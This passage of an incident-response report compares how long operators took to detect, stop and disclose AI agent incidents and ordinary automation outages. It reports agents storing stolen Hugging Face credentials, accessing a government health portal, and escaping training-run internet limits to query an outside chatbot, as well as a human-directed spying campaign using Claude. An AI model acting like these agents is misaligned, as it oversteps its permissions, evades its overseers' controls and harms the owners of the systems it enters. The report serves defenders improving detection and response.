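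On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face also recognised the outside account. Once the companies compared evidence, they made the connection in less than a day.

Attribution was slow mainly because nobody had reason to compare the two sets of records earlier. A signed agent identity might have shortened the search, but an agent that steals a user's credential appears under that user's name. Operators can prepare by agreeing with their main suppliers on whom to contact and what information to exchange, such as server names, account names and hashes of stolen keys.

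### Two other incidents at OpenAI

An OpenAI agent accessed the Australian government's Medicare portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI knew about the access in August and reported it to the government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. The exact day in August isn't known, so between 44 and 74 days passed before OpenAI knew, and another 10 to 40 before it told the government.

The second delay matters because the owner of a system often can't recognise an agent's visit until someone reports it. If a portal kept its flow records for 30 days, it would have deleted those from 18 June in mid-July, before OpenAI knew that anything had happened. To investigate after 84 days, the owner needs at least 84 days of records.

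On 20 September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around limits on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and reported the incident by 25 September. It also said it would pause other work in which its most capable models use tools. The Associated Press linked that pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government sites. The dates don't show how long the agent was active before an alarm or how long OpenAI took to stop the run.

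### Attacks directed by people

Agents can act much faster when people use them to attack. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Anthropic's model Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first reported "thousands of requests per second" and later corrected this.

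Even two requests a second come to 7,200 an hour, more than 22 times the hourly average at Hugging Face on 11 July. A request isn't necessarily an action on a victim's network, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. People still approved the main steps between phases of the campaign.

Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 because it supplied the model and could examine the accounts using it. It investigated for about ten days, banning accounts as it identified them, and disclosed the campaign publicly about two months after detecting it. Anthropic gave no start date, so it is unknown how long the campaign ran before detection.

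Sysdig, the security vendor that compared agents' logs with kernel records, reported that in an attack it named JADEPUFFER, the attacker's agent repaired its own failed step in 31 seconds. At that rate, the agent could make 116 repairs in the hour that OpenAI's new targets allow. One repair in one attack is too little evidence for an average, but it suggests that blocking a single route may gain a defender very little time. Withdrawing the credential or isolating the machine would work better.

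### Outages caused by ordinary automation

Operators' own automation can fail quickly without any AI. Neither of the following outages was caused by an AI agent.

On 20 October 2025, two copies of an Amazon Web Services (AWS) program were updating the DNS records for DynamoDB, a database on which many other services depend. One copy had fallen behind. It had checked earlier that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it wrote the plan, a newer one was in place. It overwrote that newer plan, and a clean-up job then deleted the old plan, which left the DNS record for DynamoDB's regional address empty.

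According to Amazon's post-mortem, the failure began at 06:48 UTC. Engineers took 50 minutes to identify the cause and 2 hours and 37 minutes in total to restore the DNS records. Customers couldn't launch new virtual servers normally for about 14 hours. The automation couldn't repair the damage, and the failure also affected some internal tools the engineers needed. A network-management agent could make the same mistake if it acted on an outdated approval.

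During routine maintenance on 4 October 2021, a command disconnected Facebook's data centres from one another. A bug in a checking tool had let the command through. Facebook's DNS servers then withdrew their routes from the internet. The outage was obvious without an alarm, but it lasted about six hours because the failed network also carried many of the tools for repairing it. Facebook's out-of-band network was down too, so engineers had to travel to the data centres, where physical security slowed them further.

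### The lags compared

In this table, "start" means the first known harmful step.

| Incident | Start to discovery | Discovery to first stop or repair | Start to disclosure | Main known cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal server, June 2026 | About a day | 8 days | Up to 2 months | Slow decision to act |
| Hugging Face intrusion, at Hugging Face | Under 58 hours | Unknown; under 58 hours in total | 5 days | Signals that nobody had connected |
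| Hugging Face intrusion, at OpenAI | 8 to 9 days | Attack already over | 10 days | Unread records, then attribution |
| Medicare portal | 44 to 74 days | Unknown | 84 days, to the government | Slow notification after discovery |
| OpenAI training run, September 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Within 5 days | Unknown |
| GTG-1002 | Unknown | Bans over about 10 days | At least 2 months | Unknown |
| AWS, October 2025 | 50 minutes to find the cause | 1 hour 47 minutes | Visible to customers at once | Diagnosis and manual repair |
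| Facebook, October 2021 | Almost immediate | About 6 hours | Visible to customers at once | No access to repair tools |

The outages lasted hours, while several of the agent incidents lasted days or weeks. Operators notice an outage because it interrupts customers, but an agent that copies data may leave every service working, as at Hugging Face, and then they discover it only if someone examines the records.

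Each problem needs a different remedy. If telemetry is missing, the operator needs another sensor. If telemetry was collected but not read, the operator needs a detector or a person to review it. If attribution is uncertain, the operator needs shared identifiers and contacts at other companies. If the alarm was correct but the agent kept running, the operator needs to change who may stop the agent and what they must prove first. More telemetry could make this last problem worse, because the same staff would have more alerts to dismiss.

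### Which incidents become public

An average response time calculated from these cases would be misleading, because they include only incidents that were discovered and made public. Suppose an operator has 100 incidents in a year. Automatic checks end 90 of them within a minute, and nobody writes about them. Eight last for days and become public, and the operator never discovers the other two. The average for the published cases would be several days, although most incidents ended within a minute, and it would leave out the two worst incidents, which were never discovered.

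The companies involved wrote most of these accounts. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only events up to 13 July, which left out OpenAI's alert on 19 July. The review also excluded OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI is therefore the only source for its response times, although it says that outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, validated its key findings.

An operator can get better figures from its own alarms. For each alarm, including those that turn out to be harmless, it can log when the agent first acted, when the activity was first recorded, when the first alarm went off, when a person read it, when the agent was stopped, and when anyone affected was told. After a few months, the operator would know where the longest delay between these steps is.
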